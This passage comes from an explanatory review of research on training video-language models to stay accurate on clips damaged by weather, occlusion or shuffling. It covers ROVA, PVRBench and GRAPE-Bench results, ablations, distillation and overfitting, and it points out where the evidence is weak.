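The model then helps choose its training examples by comparing its responses to the two versions. If it is confidently right and consistent on both, ROVA discards the example as too easy. If the responses differ greatly or are wrong, ROVA stores the example and tries it again later, when the model may have improved, and drops it if it is still too hard after several attempts. All other examples go straight into training.

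During training, the model answers from both the clean and the damaged clip. The clean response is a fixed reference, and the response to the damaged clip earns a reward for the right format, the right answer and similarity to the clean response in both reasoning and answer. Without a separate reward for the right answer, the model could score well by repeating a mistake it made on the clean clip.

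The table gives accuracy on PVRBench before and after ROVA, in per cent.

| Model | Damaged, before | Damaged, after | Clean, before | Clean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied-R-7B | 42 | 50 | 54 | 55 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 31 | 40 | 46 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33 | 47 | 51 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45 | 56 | 57 | 59 |
| Qwen3-VL-13B | 40 | 52 | 53 | 56 |

ROVA added 8 to 14 points on damaged clips and only 1 to 3 on clean ones, while Robust-TO's gains were large on both. This suggests that ROVA taught the models something specific to damage. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 14 points on the same damaged clips, so much of the original loss must have come from failing to use evidence that was still in the clips, rather than from missing information.

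The models may instead have learned to recognise the effects of this particular software, which produced both the training and the test damage. An ablation on Qwen3-VL-13B partly addresses this. After training on only weather and occlusion, the model scored 52.9% under camera shake and 53.6% under changes in lighting, compared with 45.4% and 47.1% after training with random masks of a fixed shape. The learning therefore carries over to unseen effects, at least within the same software. The comparison can't isolate the benefit of damage that changes smoothly over time, because the realistic masks also differ from the random ones in shape and placement.

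### What shuffling teaches

In a separate ablation, He, Boo and Yoon found that shuffling the training frames gave a smaller but consistent gain. Rewarding similarity to the reasoning in the clean response mattered most, followed by discarding easy examples.

The gain from shuffling may come from the model learning to ignore frame order rather than to use it better. A model can't tell which object appeared first from a shuffled clip unless timestamps reveal the original order, but ROVA still rewards it for giving the same answer as it did for the unshuffled clip. The easiest way to earn that reward is to guess the most plausible order, which models seemed to do when Ahn and colleagues rearranged events. Repeating that test before and after ROVA training would show whether the training makes models guess this way more often.

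### How much comes from damage and how much from training

A model can also improve just from more training on video questions. He, Boo and Yoon compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 43% on this test before training.

| Training | Accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 71.6 |
| With damaged clips and agreement | 48% | 142.8 |
| Full ROVA, with selected examples | 53% | 134.4 |

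Ordinary training accounts for 2 of the 10 points, damage and agreement for another 3, and example selection for the other 5. Example selection also saves a little computing time, but ROVA still takes almost twice as long as ordinary training.

These shares are tentative because the paper's text differs from the table on the last step, which it gives as a rise from 37% to 47%. The 47% matches the model's score on damaged clips in the main results, while the table's 53% matches its score on clean clips. The table may therefore report accuracy on clean clips, in which case it does little to explain the gain on damaged ones.

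### From artificial to natural damage

Robust-TO and ROVA were tested on artificial damage. In the GRAPE-Bench study, He and colleagues tested whether training on artificial damage also helps with driving footage from real rain, snow, fog and darkness. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 30,924 questions about damaged clips, with only the correct option letter as the target. Its accuracy on the 1,716 questions about natural footage rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, averaged over three training runs. This is slightly higher than the 80.8% scored by Qwen3.6-27B without fine-tuning.

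Accuracy rose by 5.5 points in rain, 4.5 at night, 4.1 in snow and 2.8 in fog. The training removed roughly a sixth to a fifth of the model's errors in every condition, and the model had the fewest errors in fog to begin with.

The team kept the vision encoder frozen and adapted only the language model. The encoder's output for each frame, including rainy ones, was therefore the same before and after training, so any visual evidence behind the new correct answers was already in that output. The language model learned to use that output better, or it learned something about the questions.

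The experiment can't separate these two possibilities because it has no control model trained on clean versions of the same clips, with the same questions and answer format. If such a model also reached about 81%, the damage would have contributed nothing. That result is plausible because more than a quarter of the synthetic clips show driving and the natural questions follow the same three-level design. Most of the gain on the two easier levels also came within the first 3,000 questions, a tenth of the total, which looks more like learning a format than learning to cope with a dozen kinds of damage.

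### A teacher that sees the clean clip

He and colleagues also trained a version that writes a short explanation before it answers. They first fine-tuned it on explanations that the original model had written for the clean clips, which gave 78.1% accuracy on natural footage. They then used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student received the damaged clip and wrote its own explanation, while the teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, received the clean clip. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word raised accuracy to 80.4%.

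A teacher that saw only the clean clip did just as well, with 80.8%, as the one that also saw the correct answer, so the answer was not needed for this result. The team reported the version with the answer because it had scored slightly higher on synthetic validation questions, 87.5% against 87.3%.

Even so, the improvement may not have come from showing the teacher the clean clip, because distillation also added another pass through the training questions and a further reward for the correct answer. The right comparison to test this would be a teacher that saw the damaged clip. Each reasoning result also comes from a single training run, and the final accuracy was no better than that of the simpler fine-tuning, which used about half as much computing time.

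### When more training hurts

A model that fits artificial damage more closely can do worse on natural footage. At a high learning rate of 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, He and colleagues extended fine-tuning from half a pass through the data to two passes. Accuracy on synthetic validation questions rose from 85.7% to 87.4%, while accuracy on natural footage fell from 77.8% to 75.0%, below the 76.7% the model scored before fine-tuning.

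Lowering the learning rate to 10<sup>−5</sup> raised accuracy on natural footage by nearly 7 points, to 81.8% after two passes, while accuracy on synthetic data stayed almost the same, at 87.3%.
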